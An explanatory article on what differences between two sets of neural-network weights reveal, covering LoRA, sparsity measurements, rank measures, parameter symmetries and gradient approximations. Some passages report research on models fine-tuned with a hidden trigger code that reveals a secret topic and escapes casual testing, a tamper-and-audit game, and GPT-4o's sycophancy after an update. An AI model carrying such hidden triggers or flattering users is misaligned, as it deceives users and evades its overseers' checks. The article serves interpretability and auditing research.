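# What a change in a neural network's weights shows, and how to find out what it does

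## What is a weight diff, and why compare it with the bytes of a picture?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights, or parameters. A training program sets them by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs fit many examples. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

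Developers keep changing a model's weights after this first training, for example to correct a fault or add newer facts. A weight diff lists the new value of each weight minus its old value. Anyone who has both versions of the model can compute the diff, but knowing what the new version will do differently is much harder. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe weight diffs as "not generally interpretable" in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. The bytes of an image file are a more familiar example of the same difficulty.

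### Weights, checkpoints and behaviour

Most of a network's weights are in large tables of numbers, called matrices, which the network applies layer by layer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of GPT-3's checkpoint as 350 gigabytes, which works out to two bytes per weight.

Hu and colleagues write a language model as P(y | x), the probability of an output text y given an input text x. The model's weights, Φ, determine P. A model's behaviour is this whole function, across every possible x. The definition uses probabilities because a chatbot usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same version can answer the same question differently. It also means that a small shift in the probability of one output counts as a change in behaviour. An undated post, *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable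 model diffs*, describes a hypothetical developer who trains a model further every day on fresh news. Afterwards the model gives a different probability to "convex" as the missing word in a sentence about Platonic solids. It may still fill the gap correctly, but its behaviour has changed, and it is hard to see why a day's news would cause that.

This further training on chosen examples is called fine-tuning. The developer starts from the trained weights Φ₀ (the base model) and collects pairs of texts, such as articles and their summaries. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the probability of the right summaries. It changes the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process. The fine-tuned model has weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the weight diff. In full fine-tuning, the diff has one entry for each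 of the model's weights, so fully fine-tuning GPT-3 for a single task produces a diff with 175 billion entries.

Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that trains far fewer numbers and gives the diff a simpler form. LoRA leaves each old matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, W₀ can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. If B is a single column and A a single row, they hold 24,576 numbers between them, but their product still has 151 million entries, most or all of which can differ from zero. The rank of this change, meaning the number of independent directions in which it acts, is one. On the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried, a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3. With a rank of four, applied to only two kinds of matrix, the file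 they had to save for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user still needs the old checkpoint to run the result. The developer can also add BA to W₀ permanently, and nothing in the merged matrix then shows that it was updated.

Subtracting one checkpoint from another makes sense only if they have the same architecture, with matrices of the same sizes in the same places. Adding the diff to the old checkpoint gives the new checkpoint, which determines the new model's probabilities for every input. The subtraction therefore loses no substantial information, but it is difficult to get from the numbers to a description of their effect.

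### Many bytes and no pixel, a few bytes and a whole sky

PNG, a common image format, shows how different those two things can be. W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* defines how a program stores a picture. The program filters the pixels row by row, a reversible step that makes the data easier to compress. It then compresses the rows and splits the result into chunks, each with a four-byte checksum that helps other programs detect damage. A program that opens the file reverses these steps and recovers every pixel.

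Image editors let users choose how much to compress a file. The GIMP manual page *Export Image as PNG* explains that this compression loses no image data, and that the only reason to choose a lower level is to save time on a slow computer. Suppose a photographer saves the same picture at level 9 and again at level 1. The compressed parts of the two files will typically differ over most of their length, and one file will be larger. Counting the changed bytes would therefore suggest a large change to the picture, even though every pixel is the same.

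Conversely, changing a few bytes can change much of the picture in a PNG with indexed colour. Each pixel in such a file holds only a number, which points to an entry in a palette of at most 256 colours, and each entry has three bytes, for red, green and blue. Suppose a cartoon landscape is 1,000 pixels wide and its top 400 rows are sky, in one flat blue. Those 400,000 pixels all point to the same palette entry, so editing its three bytes can turn the whole sky orange without changing the pixel data. Only the palette chunk's four-byte checksum also has to change, so the two files differ in at most seven bytes. An edit of the same size to a text comment stored in the file would not change the picture.

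The effect of a byte thus depends on where it is in the file and what the decoding program does with it. The comparison suggests that something similar is true of weights, and that neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the changes reliably predicts the change in behaviour. Experiments on networks are needed to test whether they work this way.

### Running a model as rendering

Tools for comparing files already show changes to images as pictures. A comment in the source code of one such tool, journey's *imagediff.rs*, calls a text diff of an image "useless" because it amounts to the message "Binary files differ". The program decodes both versions and displays them. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, does the same, and its *Working with non-code files* describes three ways to compare the pictures. The user can view them side by side, drag a slider across them, or fade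 one into the other to spot an icon that has moved by two pixels.

Running a language model is like rendering an image file. A tester gives the same prompt to the old and new versions and compares their outputs, as the user of an image tool compares two pictures rather than the bytes in their files.

A still image has only one rendering, so a program can decode both files, subtract one picture from the other, and get a complete list of the changed pixels. The comparison with a model is limited because a model's output depends on its input. One prompt shows the function P at only one point, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

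Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each of a set of models to bring up a certain topic only if the user's message opened with a secret code, a condition that researchers call a trigger. For one of them, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, the topic was basketball. When the message began "Your SEP code is 432123" and then asked whether language models are smart, the model compared them to the star players of an NBA team and mentioned LeBron James. With the code 123456, or with no code, it replied like any other assistant. Goel and colleagues then put 20 random questions, without the code, to each of 100 such models and had a second model guess the hidden topic from the replies. The guesses averaged 1.38 on a five-point scale where higher is better. A tester can therefore compare two versions of a model on a fair number of prompts and miss a difference in how they behave. The researchers planted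 these triggers on purpose, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary updates contain anything similar.

Rendering can hide a change in ordinary documents too. If an author changes the address behind a link, the visible page stays the same, so GitHub adds a small tooltip to alert reviewers. For documents with embedded HTML, the markup language of web pages, GitHub advises reviewers to check both the rendered page and the source, which is good advice as long as they can read the source.

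### Why programmers can read a diff

Computer code is the standard example of a source that people can read. Programmers track changes to it with Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project and shows the difference between two of them as a list of removed and added lines. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) points out that Git's designers had small text files such as source code in mind. If a change to one line of an online shop's code raises `vat_rate` from 0.20 to 0.25, a programmer can predict roughly what will happen before running anything. She can also search for every other line that uses the name, and the division of the code into functions and files keeps most effects fairly local. Her prediction may still be wrong, because a one-line change sometimes affects distant parts of the program, which is why programmers run tests.

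A weight has an address (its row and column in a particular matrix in a particular layer) but no label for what it does. Ordinary training also doesn't require each function to stay in one place. In a standard dense network, every input passes through every layer's matrices, so the same weight can contribute to an answer about tax and an answer about basketball.

Kandpal and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to bring Git to machine learning. Git LFS, an existing extension for large files, can report only whether two checkpoints are bitwise identical. Their own extension, Git-Theta, treats a checkpoint as a collection of parameter groups, such as individual weight matrices, and lists the groups that changed. It saves storage by keeping new values only for those groups, and it helps contributors merge their separate work. But the list shows where the weights changed and reveals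 little about how the model's behaviour changed. The post on Git for models treats fine-tuning as a fork (a separate line of development) and checkpoints as diffs, and it calls for a method that would explain the difference between two models in terms a person can understand.

### Where "model diffing" came from

AI safety researchers had already given that wish a name, model diffing. LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, a wiki entry on a forum where many of them publish, traces the phrase to a November 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety* (evhub, 2019). In it, Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, sets out the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team, a group that studied the inner workings of neural networks. The post describes model diffing as a systematic way of comparing models to find out what differs "from the point of view of high-level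 concepts and abstractions". The idea seems to be slightly older than the post. A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, credits the Clarity team with stating the problem in 2018 and mentions that Roger Grosse developed it independently in unpublished work.

The term has since spread, and its meaning varies. LessWrong's entry also gives a narrower meaning, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* applies it to a search for differences in behaviour.

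Its first proponents wanted the people supervising a model's training to be able to inspect each change as it happened. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also describes an "auditing game" that the Clarity team used to measure its progress. One researcher tampers with a network, for example by making it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what the first one did by examining the network's internals, without looking at its errors. The second researcher receives only the altered network, which makes the game harder than comparing two versions.

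By 2024 the hope was expressed as an analogy with software. Programmers review an update by its diff, and the article in the Transformer Circuits Thread proposes that developers might review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed from one they have already deployed. The article describes its first results as very preliminary, and the method produced many items its authors could not interpret. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post from June 2025, argues that the changes from fine-tuning should be easier to understand than a whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes.

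Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes the most confident case for comparing models. It argues that the usual tests cover only risks somebody has already thought of, and that checking a new model from scratch is like looking for security flaws in a million lines of code. A programmer with a diff tool can read just the 50 lines that changed. Anthropic suggests that a similar tool for models might have flagged the sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update in April 2025. This is conjecture, since nobody at Anthropic had applied the method to that model. Anthropic also warns that the method is "not a silver bullet", because one comparison can turn up thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may matter.

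A diff saves a programmer work when 50 lines in a million have changed, because it leaves out the unchanged lines. Full fine-tuning can change nearly every weight, and then the list of differences is about as long as the model. Reviewing a model by its changes can therefore save work only if few things have changed at some other level of description, which is presumably why the 2019 definition refers to concepts rather than weights. Anthropic's second analogy has a similar gap. An editor who trusts last year's encyclopedia needs to check only the new entries, because the old ones haven't changed, but training a model on the news could also introduce errors about Platonic solids.

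## What can be measured by comparing two sets of weights?

Anyone with both checkpoints can measure the difference between their weights, even if they can't interpret it by reading it. The common measurements range from checking whether the two files are identical to analyzing the internal structure of each matrix, and none requires running the model.

### Has the file changed?

The quickest check is to compare file hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string, H(file). The same file always gives the same string, and nobody has found two different files that share one. If H(old) = H(new), the checkpoints are for all practical purposes identical, and the update changed no weights. If the hashes differ, a reviewer can't tell whether one weight changed or all of them, because flipping a single bit in a 350-gigabyte file produces an unrelated string.

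Two checkpoint files can have different hashes even if their weights are identical. A checkpoint file usually has a header, and editing a note in it or saving the same matrices in a different order changes the file's hash. Hashing each matrix separately avoids most of these false alarms and shows which matrices changed. Git-Theta's list of changed parameter groups gives roughly the same information.

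### How many weights changed?

The next measurement counts entries. If a model has n weights, with old values θ⁰ and new values θ¹, the share that stayed the same is

1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ is the number of entries that are not zero. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, call this share the update sparsity.

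The count depends on how the file stores numbers. Developers usually release checkpoints in bfloat16, which takes two bytes per weight. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two just below the number) and seven hold the number's position between that power and the next. Seven bits allow 128 positions, so the storable values between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart.

Between 1 and 2 this spacing is 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1.0 changes nothing, because the result rounds back to 1.0. A weight near 0.01 lies between 1/128 and 1/64, where the spacing is about 0.00006, so the same addition moves it by about 16 steps.

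In general, the gap between a weight w and the next value the format can store is between |w|/256 and |w|/128. If a change is less than half the gap, the weight rounds back to its old value. Rounding therefore erases every change smaller than |w|/512 and some changes of up to |w|/256.

### The dispute over sparse updates

Researchers have used this count mainly to compare two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, such as the article summaries described earlier. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

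Mukherjee and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. In ten models trained with reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% had not changed. The researchers treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, whatever the size of the weight.

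Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected to this fixed tolerance. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has doubled and crossed about 134 bfloat16 steps, yet the rule counts it as unchanged. They proposed a tolerance that scales with the weight, so that two values count as equal only if

|θ¹ᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ| ≤ 0.001 × max(|θ⁰ᵢ|, |θ¹ᵢ|)

Two different bfloat16 values normally differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, so a pair passes this test only if the stored values are identical, just as in a bit-by-bit comparison. With the new test, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

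They measured a more recent set of models, however, so the stricter test doesn't account for the whole drop. The appendix of the earlier paper gives a cleaner comparison, because Mukherjee and colleagues recount the same checkpoints with smaller tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the unchanged share falls from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in another, but barely changes in a third (68.5% to 68.1%). Across the 12 checkpoints in the appendix, the range becomes 50% to 88%. Even with the original tolerance, one of the 12 is at 53.2%, below the paper's stated minimum of 68.5%.

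The two kinds of training still differ after the correction, but the training text may be the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. They count direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, as reinforcement learning. When the answers were unlike the model's own, DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged.

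The two groups disagree about why so many weights don't change. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that training never updates most of them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which suggests that the weights had been receiving updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared weights before and after a single step of reinforcement learning. In five models from three families, about 99% of the weights were bitwise unchanged in bfloat16. Yet about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, so training was pushing on nearly every weight. At their learning rate, one step typically moves a weight by about 0.000003. They estimate that a weight of 0.01, a typical size, must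 move by about 0.00004 to reach a new bfloat16 value, which would take some 13 steps in the same direction.

The small changes can still add up because training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a four-byte format with much finer spacing. The software applies each change to the master copy and rounds only the copy it uses for computing. A change may therefore appear in the bfloat16 file many steps after it started to build up. This is why 99% of weights can look unchanged after one step, but far fewer do after a full training run.

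Without a float32 master copy of the weights, updates that are rounded away are lost for good. Singh (2026) examined 12 open codebases for training models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. Nine had a default or documented recipe that kept trainable weights in bfloat16 with no float32 copy. Five of those nine train only LoRA matrices or other small additions, at learning rates where steps of the usual size survive rounding, but the other four train full weight matrices. Singh also ran training without the copy and checked every hundredth step. Rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bfloat16 weights at each step checked.

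Training without the copy sometimes made the robots much worse at their tasks. One model, π0.5, completed 89.0% of simulated tasks when trained without the copy and 97.7% when trained with it. At a learning rate ten times lower, the figures were 5.1% and 80.9%, although both versions were undertrained at that rate. Singh tested only two models on one set of tasks, so the size of the gain for other models and tasks is unknown. The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, still fell in the runs without the copy, so monitoring it did not reveal the problem.

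The count of changed weights is a reliable measure of how two files differ, but much less reliable as evidence about the training. A user of a bfloat16 release runs the rounded weights, so an exact comparison of two such releases misses nothing that could affect that user. However, a low count is poor evidence that the developer intended a small or targeted change. The count can also help establish where a model came from. In 40 public fine-tuned versions of the robot model SmolVLA, Singh found that a median of 22% of the entries in six matrices were still bit-identical to the original, compared with 0.1% in a model trained from scratch.

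### How large is the change, and where is it?

Counting treats a tiny change and a huge one alike. The Euclidean size of the diff takes account of magnitude:

‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ¹ᵢ − θ⁰ᵢ)² )

Dividing the size of the change by ‖θ⁰‖, the size of the original weights, makes models of different sizes comparable. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports this ratio for thirteen released pairs of models, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to and from numbers. In seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version, the ratio was between 1.2% and 12.7%. For a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B specialised in mathematics, it was 156%.

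A single figure for size doesn't show how the change is distributed across the weights. One weight that moves by 0.1 gives the same Euclidean norm as 10,000 weights that each move by 0.001. An update can also be small overall even though it changes nearly every weight.

Altaf also recommends a check on whether the two checkpoints belong together. The cosine between them,

θ⁰ · θ¹ / (‖θ⁰‖ ‖θ¹‖)

is close to 1 if one is a lightly changed copy of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the seven instruction-following models it was at least 0.99. For the supervised checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose training data is public, the cosine with the main released base model was 0.00. The two didn't even share a random starting point. Altaf found a much better match (0.995) in an intermediate checkpoint that the developers had published on a separate branch, though the developers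 have not confirmed the explanation. Anyone who subtracted the obvious pair would have got a full list of differences between two unrelated models.

A reviewer can locate a change by computing the same measurements for each matrix. Matrix ℓ's share of the squared size is ‖ΔW_ℓ‖² / ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖², and adding the shares of the matrices in a layer gives that layer's share. Sometimes the result only reflects which parts the developer chose to train. For example, the default recipe for SmolVLA trains just the part of the model that produces movements, so all of the change is there.

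When training can alter every weight, the change tends to be spread across the network. Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found a similar share of unchanged weights in nearly every matrix. The exception was the small set of layer normalisation weights, which rescale values between operations and hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues compared the positions of the changed weights in one layer of five models, which different reinforcement learning runs had produced from the same starting model. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of positions changed in both by the number changed in either. The average was about 0.58, against about 0.43 by chance, and the changes formed visible stripes along rows or columns. Since the runs used different data, the stripes seem to depend heavily on the starting model and may reveal little about what the model learned.

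### Rank and singular values

The remaining measurements describe the structure of the change within a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix ΔW as a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, as in a rank-one LoRA update. Each piece is called a direction, and its strength is its singular value. The singular values, from largest to smallest, are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, where r is the smaller of the matrix's height and width. This list is the matrix's spectrum, and the number of values above zero is its rank.

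The number of changed entries does not determine the rank of a change. If a square matrix with 1,000 rows changes only along its diagonal, just 1,000 of its million entries change, but the change has the full rank of 1,000. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse updates in their models had between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank. A rank-one LoRA update, however, can change every entry, as in the GPT-3 example. A reviewer with both checkpoints should see a very different pattern for a merged LoRA update, because the change in each adapted matrix would have only a few large singular values, and the rest would be small values caused by rounding error.

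Exact rank tells you little about full fine-tuning, because almost any disturbance makes every singular value slightly larger than zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, and Altaf compared five. In the formulas below, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² is the share of the squared size in direction i, and qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. The last three columns give each measure as a fraction of the maximum rank, averaged over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

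| Measure | Formula | Instruction tuning | Shuffled words | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ ≥ 0.01 σ₁ | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 0.816 | 0.745 | 0.928 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 0.716 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 0.381 | 0.202 | 0.754 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.436 |

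The measures of rank differ in how much they emphasize the strongest directions. Suppose a matrix has one direction of strength 10 and 100 directions of strength 1. The threshold count is 101, the effective rank about 89, the energy rank 81, the participation ratio about 4 and the stable rank 2. All five values are correct, and real updates have a similar shape to this matrix.

The noise column gives values for the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The real update is only 2% below this noise by the threshold count, but 78% below it by stable rank. Altaf at first concluded from the threshold count of 97% that instruction tuning changes a matrix in almost every possible way, with no structure, which was premature without the comparison to noise. Stable rank needs the baseline as well, because its value for noise depends on the shape of the matrix. For a random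 matrix with m rows and n columns, it is close to mn / (√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and about half for the long, thin ones in this model.

A large difference from noise is weak evidence that an update contains anything interesting. In the "shuffled words" runs, Altaf fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order, which left little to learn beyond how often each word occurs. These runs gave the most concentrated updates. In a second model, SmolLM2-360M, the stable rank was 0.009, against 0.354 for noise. Altaf could not explain the result and ran the experiment only once on each model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary Wikipedia text and on Python code gave stable ranks of 0.093 and 0.094, almost the same as instruction tuning. The mismatched OLMo pair had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real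 supervised update.

The baseline also weakens an argument by Wu, Yang and colleagues. In *Timber* (2025), they observed that the effective rank of a model's full weight matrices hardly changes between the base and instruction-following versions, and took this as evidence that the training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the observation in Qwen3-0.6B, where the effective rank changed by 0.13%. Adding a random update of the same size to the base model changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%.

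### A complete table for one model

OLMo 2 1B shows how the measurements work together, because its developers released a checkpoint after each of three training stages. The figures come from Altaf and use the correct base model for the first stage. For matrices of these shapes, noise has a threshold count of 0.993 and a stable rank of 0.336.

| Stage | Relative size of change | Entries exactly unchanged | Threshold count | Stable rank |
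|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.939 | 0.080 |
| DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.908 | 0.012 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.922 | 0.013 |

A reviewer could see from this table that almost all of the change happened in the first stage. The 0.0% in the first stage's row is hard to interpret because the base checkpoint is in float32, and converting it to bfloat16 would alone alter most entries. The low stable ranks in the last two rows are also hard to interpret because, by Altaf's estimate, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update are stronger than anything rounding could have produced. If the table also included hashes and a breakdown by matrix, the reviewer would know whether the files were the expected ones and whether the developer had left any part of the model unchanged.

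The table would not show what the model had learned. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training with the "better" and "worse" labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance level. Both updates had a Euclidean size of 1.37, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055. The overlap between their strongest directions was 0.27, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.28 for two runs with the real labels. A reviewer could not have told from these measurements which model had learned to prefer better answers. However, this was one small model with a fairly weak preference, and detectors that learn from the spectra of many known updates may pick up more.

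## Why do the size and location of a weight change not reveal its effect?

Weight changes of the same size can have different effects, as Altaf's DPO runs show. We can see how this happens in a network with only four weights.

### A network with four weights

Many networks apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) between their multiplications. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider the network

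f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

The network has two hidden units, which compute intermediate numbers between input and output. The positive unit multiplies the input x by 1, and the negative unit multiplies it by −1. Each then applies ReLU, so the positive unit responds only when x is positive and the negative unit only when x is negative. The network multiplies their results by 2 and 3, respectively, and adds them, so the output is 10 for x = 5 and 15 for x = −5. The weights are (1, −1, 2, 3), with the two input weights listed first.

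Swapping the two units changes the weights to (−1, 1, 3, 2). All four are different, and the Euclidean size of the diff is √(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.16, but every output is the same as before because the network adds the same two terms in the opposite order. If instead only the output weight of 2 changes, to 2.1, the diff has a size of 0.1, but the output is 5% higher for every positive x.

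A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general rule behind the swap. In a network W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each hidden unit separately, reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way does not change the output. A layer with d hidden units has d! possible orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, so a layer with ten units has 3,628,800.

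ReLU also allows rescaling. For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's input weight by α and dividing its output weight by α leaves the network's output unchanged. With α = 1,000, the weights (1, −1, 2, 3) become (1000, −1, 0.002, 3). The diff's size is about 999, yet it has no effect. Some other functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, don't allow this rescaling, but the gated layers in models like Llama and Qwen allow a similar one between two of their matrices.

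Rescaling also changes what later edits do. In the original network, adding 0.1 to the positive unit's output weight raises the output from 2x to 2.1x for positive x. In the rescaled network, the same addition raises that weight from 0.002 to 0.102 and the output from 2x to 102x. The two networks behaved identically before the edit, and the edit had the same size and location in both. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity which changes under a symmetry describes the particular weights, not the function they compute. The Euclidean size of a diff is such a quantity.

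### How much symmetries matter after fine-tuning

Reordering matters most for separately trained networks. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different random starting points have very different weights but compute similar functions, and that reordering their units to match may bring the weights close together.

A fine-tuned model starts from the old weights, so each unit begins in its old position. To swap two unrelated units, training would have to change their weights by more than the weights' own size. The instruction-following models that Altaf measured changed far less than that, so large-scale reordering of their units is very unlikely.

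Slight rescaling is harder to rule out, since α = 1.01 changes a unit's weights by only about 1%. Plain gradient descent doesn't tend to rescale units, because rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged and so the gradient in that direction is zero. But common training programs adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can push the weights in that direction anyway. Part of an ordinary diff may therefore have no effect. Someone who wanted to disguise a copied model could also shuffle its units, and subtracting the weights would then show a large change even though the model's behaviour was the same.

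Diffs are also hard to read because the same diff affects different inputs differently. For most fine-tuned models, this is a bigger problem than symmetries, which are a minor one.

### One diff, many effects

For a given input x, the gradient of the output, ∇f(x), lists how quickly the output at x would change if each weight increased. When the diff Δθ is small, the change in output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the diff, entry by entry, and added up:

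f(x; θ + Δθ) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ) · Δθ

This is the first-order approximation. In the four-weight network, the gradient at x = 5 is (10, 0, 5, 0). The zeros are for the negative unit's weights, where small changes have no effect because the unit is off. At x = −5 the gradient is (0, −15, 0, 5). Raising the output weight from 2 to 2.1 gives the diff (0, 0, 0.1, 0), so the formula predicts a change of 0.5 at x = 5 and none at x = −5, which exactly matches the actual changes in output.

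The same product can also be written as

‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the diff. The size of the diff is only one of the three factors, and the other two depend on the input. If the diff points along the gradient for one prompt and at right angles to the gradient for another, it will change the first answer and leave the second almost as it was.

When two prompts have similar gradients, a small weight update that changes a model's answer to one tends to change its answer to the other in the same way, even when it shouldn't. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested this with 410 pairs of factual statements and their negations, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". For both prompts in each pair, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the answer that correctly completes the positive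 statement. If a model handled negation consistently, a small update that made "Paris" more likely after "is" would make it less likely after "is not", and the cosine between the gradients would be −1. The average cosine was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B, so a small update that teaches these models a fact will typically also make the same answer more likely in the negated sentence. They used only the weights of the last block and the output layer, which may raise the figures, because both gradients include the weights that directly produce the word "Paris".

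The approximation also shows how an average can hide changes. The average error on a set of texts has its own gradient. If the diff is at right angles to that gradient, some answers can improve and others get worse while the average stays the same. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) points out that the change in average error and the change in individual predictions measure different aspects of the same diff.

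### When the approximation fails

If the output varies smoothly with the weights, the error of the approximation is at most

½ L ‖Δθ‖²

where L limits how fast the gradient itself can change. Halving the diff therefore cuts this limit to a quarter, and doubling it makes the limit four times as large. The swap in the four-weight network is far too large a step. Its diff is (−2, 2, 1, −1), and the formula predicts that the output at x = 5 will fall by 15, when in fact it stays the same. The formula assumes that the positive unit stays on and the negative unit stays off, but the swap reverses both.

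Chang and colleagues tested the limit in the language model Qwen3-4B. For each of 100 factual prompts, they moved the weights in one layer along the prompt's gradient and compared the predicted and actual changes in the answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). The two were almost equal for steps with a Euclidean size of up to 0.001. The slope of the line relating them fell to 0.89 at a step size of 0.01 and to 0.21 at 0.1, where the prediction explained only 19% of the variation between prompts.

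Real diffs are often larger than that. Altaf's DPO updates, for example, were more than 13 times the size of the largest step. But Chang and colleagues' threshold doesn't apply directly to real diffs, because they moved the weights in the direction with the strongest effect on each prompt, whereas a real diff is spread over many directions.

Studies of fine-tuning have had mixed results. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training on 14 language tasks often followed the first-order description when they posed the task as filling in a missing word. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports small errors for models with 7 to 34 billion weights, but only on two simple tasks. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a more accurate formula, with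 a second-order term, to predict how much fine-tuning on code would damage a model's performance on its original training text. The prediction was close at low learning rates but grew less accurate as the learning rate or the amount of training text increased, usually overstating the damage.

Developers can make the approximation more reliable by keeping the model's weights near their starting values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training error, where θ₀ are the old weights. They prove a fixed limit on how far the weights can move under this penalty. For ordinary fine-tuning, which lacks the penalty, the limit they prove grows in proportion to the length of training.

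Even where the approximation is accurate, using it requires running the model on x and then working backwards through its layers to compute ∇f(x). A reviewer can use the approximation to predict the effect on a prompt she has already thought of, but she can't tell from the diff alone which prompts to choose.

### One weight, many behaviours

Gradients for different prompts overlap because networks usually store knowledge in a distributed way. Each piece of knowledge corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns.

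Suppose two hidden units have the values (3, 1) when a question is about tax and (1, 3) when it is about basketball. The network multiplies each value by an output weight and adds the results to get the score of a possible next word. Raising the first weight by 0.1 increases the score by 0.3 for tax questions and by 0.1 for basketball questions. To change only the tax answers, a developer has to change both weights, for example by (0.3, −0.1), which raises the tax score by 0.8 and leaves the basketball score unchanged.

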